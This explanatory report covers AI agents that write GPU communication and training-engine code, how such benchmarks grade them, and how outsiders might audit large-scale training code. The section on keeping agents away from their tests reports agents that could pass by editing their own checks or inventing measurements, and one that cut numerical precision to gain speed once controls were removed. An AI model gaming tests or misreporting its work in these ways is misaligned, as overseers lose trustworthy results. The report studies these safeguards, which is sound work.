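Together AI also let Gemini 3 Pro work as an agent that could compile its code, run the tests and try again. It solved 35 problems this way, up from 24 in a single attempt. Most of the improvement came from fixing syntax errors, mismatched array sizes and simple crashes. Results stopped improving after about 20 rounds.

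A few of the generated kernels were very good. One speeds up a step in NVIDIA's software for reinforcement learning, in which four GPUs each hold scores for 8,000 of a model's 32,000 tokens. The original program uses collective operations to gather all 32,000 scores on every GPU, then discards the unlikely tokens. The generated kernel avoids these operations by reading from the other GPUs' memory, and is up to 2.06 times as fast, according to the abstract of *ParallelKernelBench*.

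Together AI checked this kernel and two others on four H100 GPUs, with 100 randomised runs each. 100 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, so a rare timing bug could easily have been missed.

### CommBench

*CommBench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of hardware. Its 101 tasks include communication both within and between servers, and were run on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. Each task is a source file with the important part missing. The model writes that part, and a hidden script checks that the rest of the file is unchanged, compiles the program and tests it on random inputs.

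GPT-5.5 solved 58 tasks (57.4 per cent) in a single attempt, and in 31 of them (30.7 per cent of all tasks) its code ran at least 95 per cent as fast as the expert's. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 37 tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 34, but GPT-5.5 cost $1.91 per task and the other two less than 30 cents each. Ma, Li and colleagues then let the two cheaper models spend about as much as GPT-5.5 and gave them error messages and test results after each attempt. With this feedback, Gemini solved 67 tasks and Claude 62, and their code met the same speed threshold in 46 and 38 tasks respectively. These results show how much feedback helps, but they can't be used to rank the models because GPT-5.5 had only one attempt.

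Feedback helps less when a model lacks knowledge of the library it has to use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 20 solved tasks to 42 in five rounds, but it never solved one that used MSCCL++, a specialised communication library. In one of those tasks, an all-to-all within a server, all seven models wrote code that didn't compile, in most cases because it called functions that the library doesn't have. An engineer could avoid many such errors by giving the model the library's documentation.

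*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) does not list CommBench or ParallelKernelBench among the benchmarks that grade the final code on inputs withheld from the agent. An agent that sees its results on the grading tests can tailor its code to them, although random inputs make this harder. HPCAgent-Bench uses two secret sets of inputs, one for feedback and one for the grade.

They also let the tolerance grow with the length of a sum. Random rounding errors partly cancel, so the total error in a sum of n numbers grows roughly with √n. For a sum of 10,000 numbers, the tolerance is at least 100 times a single rounding error. One part of the benchmark runs AI-written code for 20 distributed models on 1 to 16 AMD GPUs, and counts the speed at each number of GPUs only if the results there are correct.

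### The barrier task that every model failed

One of the CommBench tasks that all seven models failed needs only one GPU. Some threads, the producers, write a block of data into memory that they share with another thread, the consumer. The consumer must not read the block until it is complete. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a barrier for this, which counts the producers as they finish. The model has to write three short functions and the program that uses them. The functions set up the barrier, signal that a producer has finished, and check whether all the producers have finished.

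With two producers, a correct run could go like this:

1. A thread sets the barrier to expect two producers. The barrier starts in phase 0.
2. Producer A writes its half of the data and reports to the barrier.
3. The consumer asks whether phase 0 is complete. It isn't, so the consumer will ask again.
4. Producer B writes its half and reports, which completes phase 0.
5. The consumer asks again, finds that phase 0 is complete, and reads the data.

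GPT-5.5's program deadlocked while its consumer was checking on the producers. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and if a program sends some threads in a group down one branch and the rest down another, the GPU may run one branch first. Here it ran the consumer's branch first, so the consumer kept checking on producers that couldn't start until the checking stopped.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's program ran the branches in the same order, but its consumer stopped waiting after a fixed number of attempts and then read memory that no producer had filled. The same mistake made the other program hang and this one return wrong numbers.

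Claude Opus 4.7 also put the consumer first, and it made a mistake with the phases. A barrier that a program reuses alternates between phase 0 and phase 1, so the consumer normally has to switch the phase it checks. This program set up the barrier again in every repetition, which returned it to phase 0, but the consumer switched anyway. In the second repetition, the consumer would check phase 1, which counts as already complete on a new barrier, so it would go ahead without waiting.

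| Model | What happened | Main mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Deadlock | Consumer ran first and asked without limit |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Wrong result | Consumer ran first, gave up and read empty memory |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Wrong result | Consumer ran first, and asked about the wrong phase |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Wrong result | Wrong type of register in an instruction |
| GLM-5.1 | Crash | Confused the numbering of an instruction's inputs |
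| Kimi-K2.6 | Didn't compile | Called a function that doesn't exist |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Didn't compile in five rounds | Left out a required part of an instruction |

Ma, Li and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too few examples of these instructions, which only recent GPUs support. That could explain the last four rows of the table. But the three strongest models wrote programs that compiled and ran, and these failed because events happened in the wrong order. CommBench's first release, in June, classes all three failures as deadlocks, including the two that produced a wrong result.

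Anyone with one suitable GPU could have found these mistakes. Code that coordinates thousands of GPUs contains many small waits like these, and a fault in any of them can stop the job or corrupt its numbers. Small tests can therefore catch a lot of bad AI-written code before it needs testing at scale.

### Getting a correct version first

Agents do better if they write a slow, correct program before trying to make it fast. *CUCo* (Varadharajan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this idea using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system gives the model documentation for the NCCL functions it needs and asks it to rewrite an ordinary NCCL program so that the GPU itself starts the communication. Once a version passes, the system searches for faster variants. It compiles each one, checks its numerical results and times it. The agent can't edit the code that does the checking.

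The resulting programs ran up to 1.57 times as fast as the originals on four types of workload, each tested on at most four A100 GPUs. When Varadharajan and colleagues removed the first stage, every program from the first five rounds of the search either failed to compile or deadlocked.

### Kernels that pass alone but fail inside a model

A kernel can pass its own tests but fail inside a complete model. *FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on writing kernels for running trained models, including the all-reduce and other parts of tensor parallelism. The agents' kernels were 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as those in production software when run in isolation, but at most 1.25 times as fast inside complete models. Only 20 per cent of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly there without changes.

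Some kernels failed because of other code by the same agent. Oliaro and colleagues first tested kernels for whole layers running on production code. When they replaced that code with the agent's own lower-level kernels, 37 per cent of the winning layers broke. These tests were mostly small, so even without a big cluster, many kernels that pass their tests can still be incorrect at the scale tested.

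A program can also produce correct numbers without doing the work in the intended way. *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* (2026) found that capable agents wrote correct C++ programs in 63 to 86 per cent of cases, but several of the supposedly parallel programs had no parallelism. The agents checked the results but rarely measured whether the programs ran faster on more processors.

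The equivalent mistake in communication code could create a scale-dependent bug. For example, an agent might write an all-reduce that copies every rank's data to every GPU, which then adds it up. This can be sensible for short messages on a few GPUs. But if each rank contributes 1 GB, each GPU needs 4 GB of memory with four ranks, which is easy to miss in a test, and about 4 TB with 4,096 ranks. A reviewer could find the bug by reading the code, or by measuring memory on two, four and eight GPUs and noticing that it doubles each time.

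### ForgeTrain's whole training engines

He et al. argue that general frameworks are slow because they serve too many purposes. The main directory of Megatron-LM has 128,275 lines of code, and any one job uses a small part of it. In ForgeTrain, agents start from an empty folder and write a new training engine for one model on one set of hardware. On NVIDIA GPUs, the engines still use NCCL, so the agents write the code that controls what is sent and when, but not the ring all-reduce itself.

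A person supplies a configuration file and a script that runs a trusted framework, such as Megatron-LM. After that, no human takes part. One agent changes the code, a fixed set of programs called the harness tests it in a real training run, and a second agent reviews the change. The engine for MiniCPM4 0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, became faster than Megatron-LM after about ten hours and reached its final speed two to three days later.

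Before the agents write the engine, the system runs the trusted framework once and records its activations, gradients, optimizer state and the order of its collectives. For MiniCPM4 0.5B, it recorded 522 tensors. The new engine must reproduce every tensor bit for bit.

As with OpGuard's comparisons, both programs must add numbers in the same order, so the test can require identical results. It would have caught the doubled all-reduce in DeepSeek-V4-Flash as soon as it compared the affected gradient. The recorded cases also include gradients too large for their number format and a run saved under one kind of parallelism and resumed under another.

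An engine on one server with eight GPUs passed the full set of comparisons and ran at about 80 per cent of Megatron-LM's speed. He and colleagues write that it is "provably computing the reference's result", but they tested it on recorded inputs and did not prove that it would match the reference on others. TrainVerify does give that kind of proof, but for an execution plan. If the reference had BLOOM's clipping bug, the agents would have to reproduce it to pass.

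ForgeTrain later drops the exact comparison, because making an engine faster often means changing the order of its calculations. The new engine then has to train as well as the reference. Its loss must stay within the normal variation between runs, its gradients must be similar in size, and the finished model must do about as well on standard tests.

Much of the communication code changed after this point. According to the log for MiniCPM4 0.5B, the agents grouped gradients into larger messages, started gathering new weights while the optimizer was still working, and split the optimizer's records across GPUs. They also moved the all-reduce of the loss into the background. Each overlap could let the code use data before it has arrived, as in the ZeRO++ race. The strictest test therefore covered a simpler version of the communication code than the one used in the long training run.

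Changes recorded in the same log suggest that the later tests may let a fault through, at least for a while. One accepted change merged several steps of the loss calculation. The next fixed a "not a number" error in that calculation and a mistake in the backward pass of the embedding. The merge could easily have caused the "not a number" error, but the log doesn't record when either fault entered the code.

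The loss can also look normal despite a communication bug, as it did in BLOOM, but ForgeTrain's long runs at least give small errors time to build up. In one comparison, a model with a billion weights was trained for 48,000 steps with each framework, and the final losses were 1.3227 and 1.3226.

The two versions of that model differed more on standard tests. The version trained by ForgeTrain's engine scored 4.71 points lower on a reasoning test, 3.50 points higher on a programming test, and 0.68 points lower on average over eight tests. In the other two comparisons, the ForgeTrain versions averaged 0.68 and 0.93 points higher. He and colleagues conclude that the engines are interchangeable with their references. That is plausible, but with only one run of each, nobody can tell whether a difference of 4.71 points is due to chance or a small fault.

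### Keeping the agent away from its tests

An agent that can edit its own tests can pass them without doing the work. In ForgeTrain, the agent that writes the engine can't change the pass conditions, the size of the test runs or the recorded results. The reviewing agent also looks for invented measurements and for changes that make the workload easier.

He and colleagues tried removing these controls. Without the harness, the agent sped up a 16-billion-weight model by storing the optimizer's numbers in BF16 instead of a 32-bit format. This kind of change can do real damage. In Amazon's tests, weights stored in BF16 lost most of their updates. In a second experiment, they kept the harness but removed the rule about training quality. The agent then treated exact agreement as a permanent requirement and avoided most of the changes that would have made the engine faster.

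The separation is limited, though, because for each new engine an agent also writes the test scripts and chooses which tensors to record before the harness locks them. A mistake at that stage, such as leaving out the gradients of one type of layer, would weaken every later test. An outside auditor would have to check these scripts before relying on their results.

### The scale of ForgeTrain's tests

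ForgeTrain's main result is a gain of 4.7 to 33.2 per cent in model FLOPs utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum calculation speed that goes into the model. The gain was measured on two to eight devices. Separate long runs tested whether the engines train correctly.

| Model | Purpose of the run | Parallelism | Devices | Gain over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Speed | Data | 2 H100s | 9.1% |
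| MiniCPM4 0.5B | Speed | Data | 2 H100s | 4.9% |
| MiniCPM5 1B | Speed | Data | 2 H100s | 4.7% |
| MiniCPM5 16B | Speed | Expert | 8 H100s | 17.7% |
| MiniCPM4 8B | Speed | Data and tensor | 8 H100s | 5.2% |
| MiniCPM5 1B | Speed | Data | 2 Ascend 910s | 15.5% |
| MiniCPM5 130M | Speed | Data | 2 Ascend 910s | 33.2% |
| MiniCPM4 0.5B | Long correctness run | Data | 16 H100s | 3.4% |
| MiniCPM5 1B | Long correctness run | Data | 32 Ascend 910s | 10.1% |
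| MiniCPM5 130M | Long correctness run | Data | 2 Ascend 910s | 8.3% |

Ascend 910s are AI chips made by Huawei. The gains in the last three rows are calculated from the speeds He and colleagues report for each engine and its reference.

The fastest engines had to pass the harness's own training checks, but no long run tested them. For MiniCPM4 0.5B, Claude Opus 5 wrote the engine for the speed test, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the one for the long run. The engine for the 130-million-weight model reached 30.6 per cent utilisation in the speed test but 24.9 per cent in the long run, on the same number of chips.

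All three long runs used only data parallelism. The tensor-parallel and expert-parallel engines passed the harness's checks, but He and colleagues did not put them through long training runs and standard tests. None of the listed configurations used pipeline parallelism, so ForgeTrain provides no evidence that agents can write a correct pipeline schedule.

*PithTrain* (2026) does include pipelines. It presents a training framework of about 11,000 lines that its developers designed to be easy for coding agents to understand and extend. Its speed tests include a run on 32 GPUs with four pipeline stages. Agents wrote some of the framework's GPU kernels, and the developers adopted each one only after it matched a reference. But the paper doesn't credit an agent with the pipeline code, which builds on a schedule that DeepSeek published.

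### From 32 devices to thousands

He et al. acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the method works for larger models. Their tests could not catch any bug that needs more than 32 ranks. The tests also provide little evidence about how an engine handles hardware failures. At the rate of interruptions that Meta reported for Llama 3, a job on 16 H100s would be interrupted about once every 130 days, so an engine with no working recovery code could still finish a long run.

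ForgeTrain raises a further problem because each engine it writes suits only one model and one arrangement of GPUs. With an ordinary framework, an engineer can run much of the same code on 16 GPUs and then on 16,000, so a successful small run is some evidence that the large one will work. ForgeTrain would write a new engine for the large job, so the small run would be evidence about its method of writing engines, but not direct evidence about the new engine's code.

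Like other rewrites, a new engine also hasn't been used for years on other people's clusters, and may never be. If every job has its own engine, each may have only one user, and a fix to one won't automatically reach the others.

### What companies report about their own training code

Several of ForgeTrain's authors work at ModelBest, which develops the MiniCPM models, so the paper is partly a company's account of its own work. It describes the long runs as production training. The models in those runs had between 130 million and one billion weights, so "production" here means that the company trained real models with the engines, not that it used thousands of GPUs.

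He and colleagues also cite AI-written code in use at two larger companies. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has found scheduling rules and matrix-multiplication kernels that are now in production, and Meta's KernelEvolve writes production kernels. A tester can check matrix multiplication on one GPU, so that result is little evidence of whether AI-written communication code works on a large cluster.

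To support a claim about communication code at production scale, a company would have to say which parts AI wrote, how many ranks ran them, what the results were compared with, and whether anyone deliberately caused failures during the tests. A statement that AI writes most of a company's code doesn't provide these details, and that code could include anything from a web page to the all-reduce used to train a frontier model.

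## Who can audit communication code without a large cluster

In an audit, someone other than the author judges whether the code does what the author claims, so the claim must be specific. "Our communication code works" is too vague to judge. A company could instead claim that its all-reduce gives every rank the right sum on any number of GPUs from 2 to 16,384, as long as no hardware fails. An auditor can accept that claim, reject it, or accept it only up to some number of GPUs.

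Testing, debugging and code review supply evidence for an audit, but they have narrower aims. A test shows whether code passes on particular inputs. Debugging finds and repairs the cause of a known failure. In a code review, a colleague reads a change and decides whether to accept it. An auditor weighs all this evidence against the whole claim and states how much of the claim it supports, for example "correct on up to 256 GPUs, unknown beyond that".

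Rejecting a claim is much easier than supporting it. One demonstrated fault is enough to reject it, even if found on a laptop. Supporting it requires evidence about every size and situation the claim covers.

The argument that few people can do this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some bugs with serious consequences appear only at full scale.
2. To judge whether code has such bugs, an auditor must reproduce them by running the code at full scale.
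3. Few people outside the leading AI laboratories have the machines.
4. Therefore, few people can audit the code.

### Do serious bugs appear only at full scale?

The known examples may not be serious enough to concern an auditor. Meta could see its slow start-ups and dropped connections, and had good reason to fix them. A regulator or a customer would worry more about a model that had learned from wrong numbers without any visible error. The best-documented cases of this, such as the BLOOM bug, needed only a few GPUs.

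But people can report only the bugs they notice. If a bug corrupted gradients only above 10,000 ranks, the few companies able to trigger it might never notice. Companies also have little chance to repeat their largest runs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* reports how long each step of restarting a job takes, and some of these times vary a lot from run to run. Meta's researchers write that they should ideally have repeated these experiments, but the largest ones used too many GPUs. So the premise is true of bugs that waste time, but nobody knows how often it is true of silent ones.

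### Does an auditor have to run the code at full scale?

Meta found the dropped connections by emulation on CPU servers, and proof tools running on one machine can check a plan for 8,192 GPUs. Meta also tested on 256 GPUs whether having replicas drop out and return makes the finished model worse, then extrapolated the results to its 100,000-GPU system.

A full-scale test can also miss a bug. If a bug appears once per million GPU-hours, a one-hour test on 16,384 GPUs has a 1.6 per cent chance of triggering it.

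The strongest objection to auditing without a large cluster is that a substitute can reveal faults only in what it reproduces. An emulator without GPUs can't expose a fault in a GPU program, and a proof that assumes collectives work can't expose a broken collective. The auditor's software may also differ from the company's in ways nobody has noticed. Wen and colleagues cite a study of 400 program failures on a Microsoft platform, which found that 35 per cent came from differences between the developer's environment and the platform's.

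### An outsider with the code and logs but no GPUs

Suppose a training job on 16,384 GPUs hangs, and the company gives an outsider the source code, the settings, the training data and a record of every rank's recent collectives and network transfers. The outsider has only a laptop, but it can hold the records. Meta's diagnostic system keeps less than 1 MB per GPU, or at most about 16 GB for a job of this size.

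The outsider compares the records and finds that 16,383 ranks joined an all-reduce while rank 9,001 started an all-gather. In the code, a rank runs an extra all-gather whenever its batch contains an empty document, and in the data, only rank 9,001 had one at that step. This explains the hang about as well as a rerun could. The outsider can also reproduce the mistake on the laptop by running two ordinary processes and giving one of them an empty document.

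When a Meta training job on 8,000 GPUs kept restarting, the training framework's error logs didn't show why. Si and colleagues used records of collectives to find the all-reduce that had failed first, then records of network transfers to find the server that had first stopped sending. An outsider with the same records could have identified that server, but someone with access to the server would still have had to confirm that its network card was faulty.

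In Amazon's tests, 50 of the 61 diagnoses led to the responsible code. The diagnoses relied on records from the failed jobs, diagnostic tools, and small tests on GPUs or CPUs. Most of the tools slow a job down, so Amazon turned them on only when it reran the failed job. Someone with only a laptop couldn't rerun the job with those tools, and would probably solve fewer cases.

Some questions would remain open even with very good logs:

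- **Did a race inside a GPU program cause the failure?** The logs show when the program started and finished, but not the order in which its threads used memory. The outsider might find a race by reading the code but couldn't show that it had caused this failure.
- **Was a chip defective?** In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Engineers worked out which server held those weights, then ran diagnostic tools on it. An outsider with the saved weights and a map of the job could do only the first part.
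- **Were the numbers right before the failure?** A large model's gradients can take up more than a terabyte at every step, so no company would keep them all.
- **Did the network slow down for a moment?** Zhang and colleagues write that network monitors in production clusters usually work in seconds, while most collectives finish in milliseconds or less.
- **Does the repair work?** The outsider can check the logic of a repair, but not how it affects timing on 16,384 GPUs.

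The outsider also has to trust the company not to have edited the logs.

An auditor can therefore explain many failures, and reject many false claims, without reproducing anything at full scale. Supporting a claim that code works on 16,384 GPUs is harder, because the auditor would have to show that a proof, a small test or an emulation would have revealed each way the code could fail. Nobody can yet do that fully for failures caused by congestion or by rare timing inside GPU programs.

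### What each amount of equipment can settle

| Equipment | Questions an auditor can settle | Questions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Can a rank number or memory position overflow? Can ranks call collectives in different orders? Given the records, which rank stalled first? | Anything that depends on GPU programs or a real network |
| One node with eight GPUs | Do collectives add whole numbers exactly? Do one step's gradients match a trusted reference? Does delaying an operation expose a race? | Traffic between nodes, and layouts that need more than eight GPUs |
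| A few dozen nodes, such as 32 with 256 GPUs | Does training recover when a rank dies? Do larger layouts combine the right gradients? How do memory and start-up time grow from 8 ranks to 256? | Unsuspected limits above 256 ranks, heavy congestion, very rare timing |
| Tens of thousands of GPUs | Does the real job start? How does the network behave when overloaded? How often does the job stop? | Rarer bugs, other layouts, and wrong numbers if there is no reference |

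A laptop can also run some proofs, such as Scalify's checks of finished models.

Auditors can test start-up code at larger scales by using ordinary servers without GPUs. At 32 imitation ranks per server, as in Meta's emulation, 32 servers could imitate 1,024 ranks. An auditor would need about 2,050 servers to go past 65,536 ranks, where Meta's connections failed. That is still a large cluster, but clusters of ordinary servers are much more common than GPU clusters.

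### Who has large clusters

The leading laboratories use most of the biggest sites but often don't own them. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 GPUs that could do the same number of calculations.

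| Site | Owner | User | H100 equivalents | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 760,000 | May 2026 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 690,000 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 560,000 | April 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 510,000 | May 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 450,000 | May 2026 |
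| Denton | CoreWeave | Not listed | 130,000 | March 2026 |
| Zhangbei | Alibaba | Alibaba | 130,000 | January 2026 |

These estimates come from Epoch AI, which also found that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A site can have far fewer chips than its total in H100 equivalents. For example, one of Google's newest chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Even at that ratio, the two smallest sites in the table would have more than 50,000 chips each. A site may also run several separate jobs instead of one large one.

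Other Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Infrawaves, run clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs too.

Governments and universities once owned many of the leading machines, but cloud companies and AI laboratories now own most AI supercomputers, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. The remaining public machines are often unsuitable for testing NVIDIA's software. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes the ten fastest supercomputers, a list that did not change between June and November (TOP500, 2026). Only three of the ten use NVIDIA GPUs, which NCCL requires. Microsoft owns one of them, Eagle. The other two, JUPITER in Germany and Alps in Switzerland, each have more than 10,000 GPUs.

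Access for American researchers is improving. In October, Georgia Tech opened Nexus, an AI supercomputer for researchers across the United States (Georgia Tech, 2026). In November, the University of Texas let the first users onto Horizon, the country's most powerful academic supercomputer (Yarbrough, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*, 2026). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Lux also went live that month (Amir, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, 2026). Lux uses AMD hardware, so it could help someone test AMD's communication library but not NCCL.

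Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* announced two much larger machines for researchers at the US Department of Energy: Equinox, with 10,000 NVIDIA GPUs, planned for delivery in 2026, and later Solstice, with 100,000. An auditor seeking time on any of these public machines would have to compete with scientists working on problems such as nuclear fusion and weather prediction.

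Cloud companies, as well as the leading laboratories, have clusters of 10,000 connected GPUs. But a cloud company that has rented a cluster to OpenAI can't readily lend it to an auditor, so very few outsiders can use one that large.

The conclusion that few can audit the code also depends on the unstated assumption that auditors must use their own machines. An auditor could instead choose the tests and watch the company run them on its cluster. The auditor would need the company's permission and a way to confirm which code was running.

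### What an hour on 16,384 GPUs would cost

GPU rental prices depend on the type of GPU, the length of the contract and demand. One hour on 16,384 GPUs would cost $32,768 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, or $65,536 at $4. A government agency or a large customer could afford either, but finding that many connected GPUs free at the same time is likely to be harder than paying for them.

A one-hour test would also cover only a small number of training steps, fewer than 180, because a normal step in Meta's large jobs took about 20 seconds and the first could take several minutes. That is enough to test start-up and see whether the network becomes congested. But to be fairly sure of seeing a bug that occurs once per million GPU-hours, a tester would need three million GPU-hours, which would cost $6 million to $12 million at the same assumed prices.

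### Which code is public

An auditor doesn't need a cluster to read code, and much of the important code is public. NVIDIA publishes NCCL and Megatron-LM, Meta publishes NCCLX, and Infrawaves publishes VCCL. PyTorch and DeepSpeed are public too.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the code that trains their leading models. The software inside network cards and switches is also often secret. An outsider who can read NCCL still doesn't know which version a company ran, what it changed, or which settings it chose.

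An auditor would need a full list of the software versions and settings used in a training run, because bugs often lie outside the code that a company wrote. In Amazon's tests, 27 of the 61 problems were in other software that the training framework relied on, mostly Megatron-LM and the code that connects it to new models.

### Possible auditors

| Auditor | Skill | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
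| Library vendors, such as NVIDIA | Know their own libraries best | Large clusters and customers' bug reports | None for their own code, and they sell chips to AI developers |
| Cloud operators | Run large jobs and diagnose network faults | The machines and network records, but often not the customer's code | The developer is a customer and may be a competitor |
| Supercomputing researchers | Decades of work on deadlocks and message passing | Public code and some public machines | Usually good, though some work with vendors |
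| Independent AI evaluators | Mostly test how models behave | Whatever the developer allows | Separate from the developer, but may depend on it for access |
| AI agents under human review | Can run checks and trace failures | Whatever their operator has | No more independent than their operator |

Cloud operators have the best access to evidence about the network, but they have a stake in what it shows. Zhang and colleagues, many of whom work for a cluster operator, write that operators need detailed monitoring to prove "network innocence", meaning a customer's problem did not come from the network. An operator acting as auditor might be too quick to blame the customer's code, so another expert should be able to examine the same records.

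Supercomputing researchers are probably the best placed to audit public communication libraries. They built tools such as MUST and ISP to find the same kinds of bug, and they can publish results that a vendor dislikes. They mostly lack access to private training code and experience of running it on tens of thousands of GPUs. Some of the best studies of NCCL and its derivatives come from university researchers working with NVIDIA or Infrawaves, which gives them access but makes them less independent.

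AI agents could make up for the shortage of experts. In Amazon's system, a second agent already reconstructs each finding from the raw records before a human confirms it. Wen and colleagues plan to release the system as open source, which would let outsiders run the same checks. The human reviewer would have to work for someone other than the developer. The audit should also use a different AI model from the one that wrote the code, since a model may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes.

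### What the Illinois audits will cover

Illinois has passed the first US law that requires independent audits of large AI developers. From January 2028, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly audit of any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million.

These audits won't normally cover communication code, because the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, to publish reports on new models, and to avoid misleading statements about those risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of a model and similar causes. The section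 doesn't mention training software, so code that sums a gradient twice would not violate it.

The audit could cover such code indirectly. Developers have to follow their own plans, so if a developer promised in its plan to have its training software independently checked, the auditor would have to find out whether the checks took place. The plan must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, and a future standard could cover training code.

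The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. These would probably not include the training code unless the plan referred to it. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor would need more access than this to run a proof tool or compare gradients.

The law's independence rules would also suit a code audit. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. These rules would exclude a cloud company that owns shares in the developer. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Even fewer would qualify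 if the audit also covered communication code.

### How to give outsiders more to work with

The proposal that needs the fewest resources is for companies to disclose their bugs. A useful bug report would give the software versions, the number of ranks in the failed job, the smallest number of ranks that reproduced the failure, and whether the job raised an error. With enough such reports, researchers could estimate what share of bugs need a large cluster to reproduce.

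A company could also publish a small test that catches the bug. Amazon's system already ends each diagnosis by writing the check that would have found the problem with the fewest resources. Of Amazon's 61 problems, 42 have been fixed or reported to the software's developers, and Amazon was the first to raise eight of them.

Companies may resist disclosure because it can embarrass them or reveal how they train their models. The Illinois law wouldn't force them to disclose, because it requires reports only of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes injury. If disclosure were voluntary, companies would still be more likely to report bugs in public software, because other people can help fix them.

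Companies could also publish traces, the records of collectives and transfers that made the laptop investigation possible. A snapshot is less than 1 MB per GPU, so one for a job on 100,000 GPUs would be less than 100 GB. A trace reveals the job's layout and some information about the model's size, so a company might agree to show it only to an auditor.

Faking a trace convincingly would take some work because each transfer has a sender and a receiver. Someone who deleted a failed transfer from one rank's records would also have to change its neighbour's. If the company published a short digital fingerprint of the trace straight after the failure, an auditor could detect any later edits.

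Another option is to increase the scale in stages and record what changes. A tester might run the same code for one hour each on 8, 64, 512, 4,096 and 32,768 GPUs. The whole series would use 37,448 GPU-hours, but the four smaller runs only 4,680. The auditor could therefore repeat the smaller runs on rented machines and watch the company do the largest.

Measurements at several GPU counts are necessary because a single measurement is a poor basis for a forecast. With Meta's customised library, connecting the ranks took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Growth in proportion to the number of GPUs would have given about 104 seconds. A series of measurements at smaller sizes might have shown that the time was growing faster than the number of GPUs.

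Staged runs are less useful for finding limits that cause sudden failures. Meta's connection queue would have passed at 32,768 ranks and failed at 98,304. The stages should therefore include sizes just below and above any limit, such as 65,536, that a reader can find in the code or the operating system.

Finally, a public supercomputer or cloud company could set aside a few hours a year for auditors. This is the only one of the four proposals that would let outsiders run code at full scale themselves, and it is the most expensive. The tests would run on that operator's network, which may differ from the developer's. Auditors would get the most from those hours by first removing every bug they can find with emulation and small tests, then using the large cluster for what they can't imitate well, such as congestion among thousands of real network cards.
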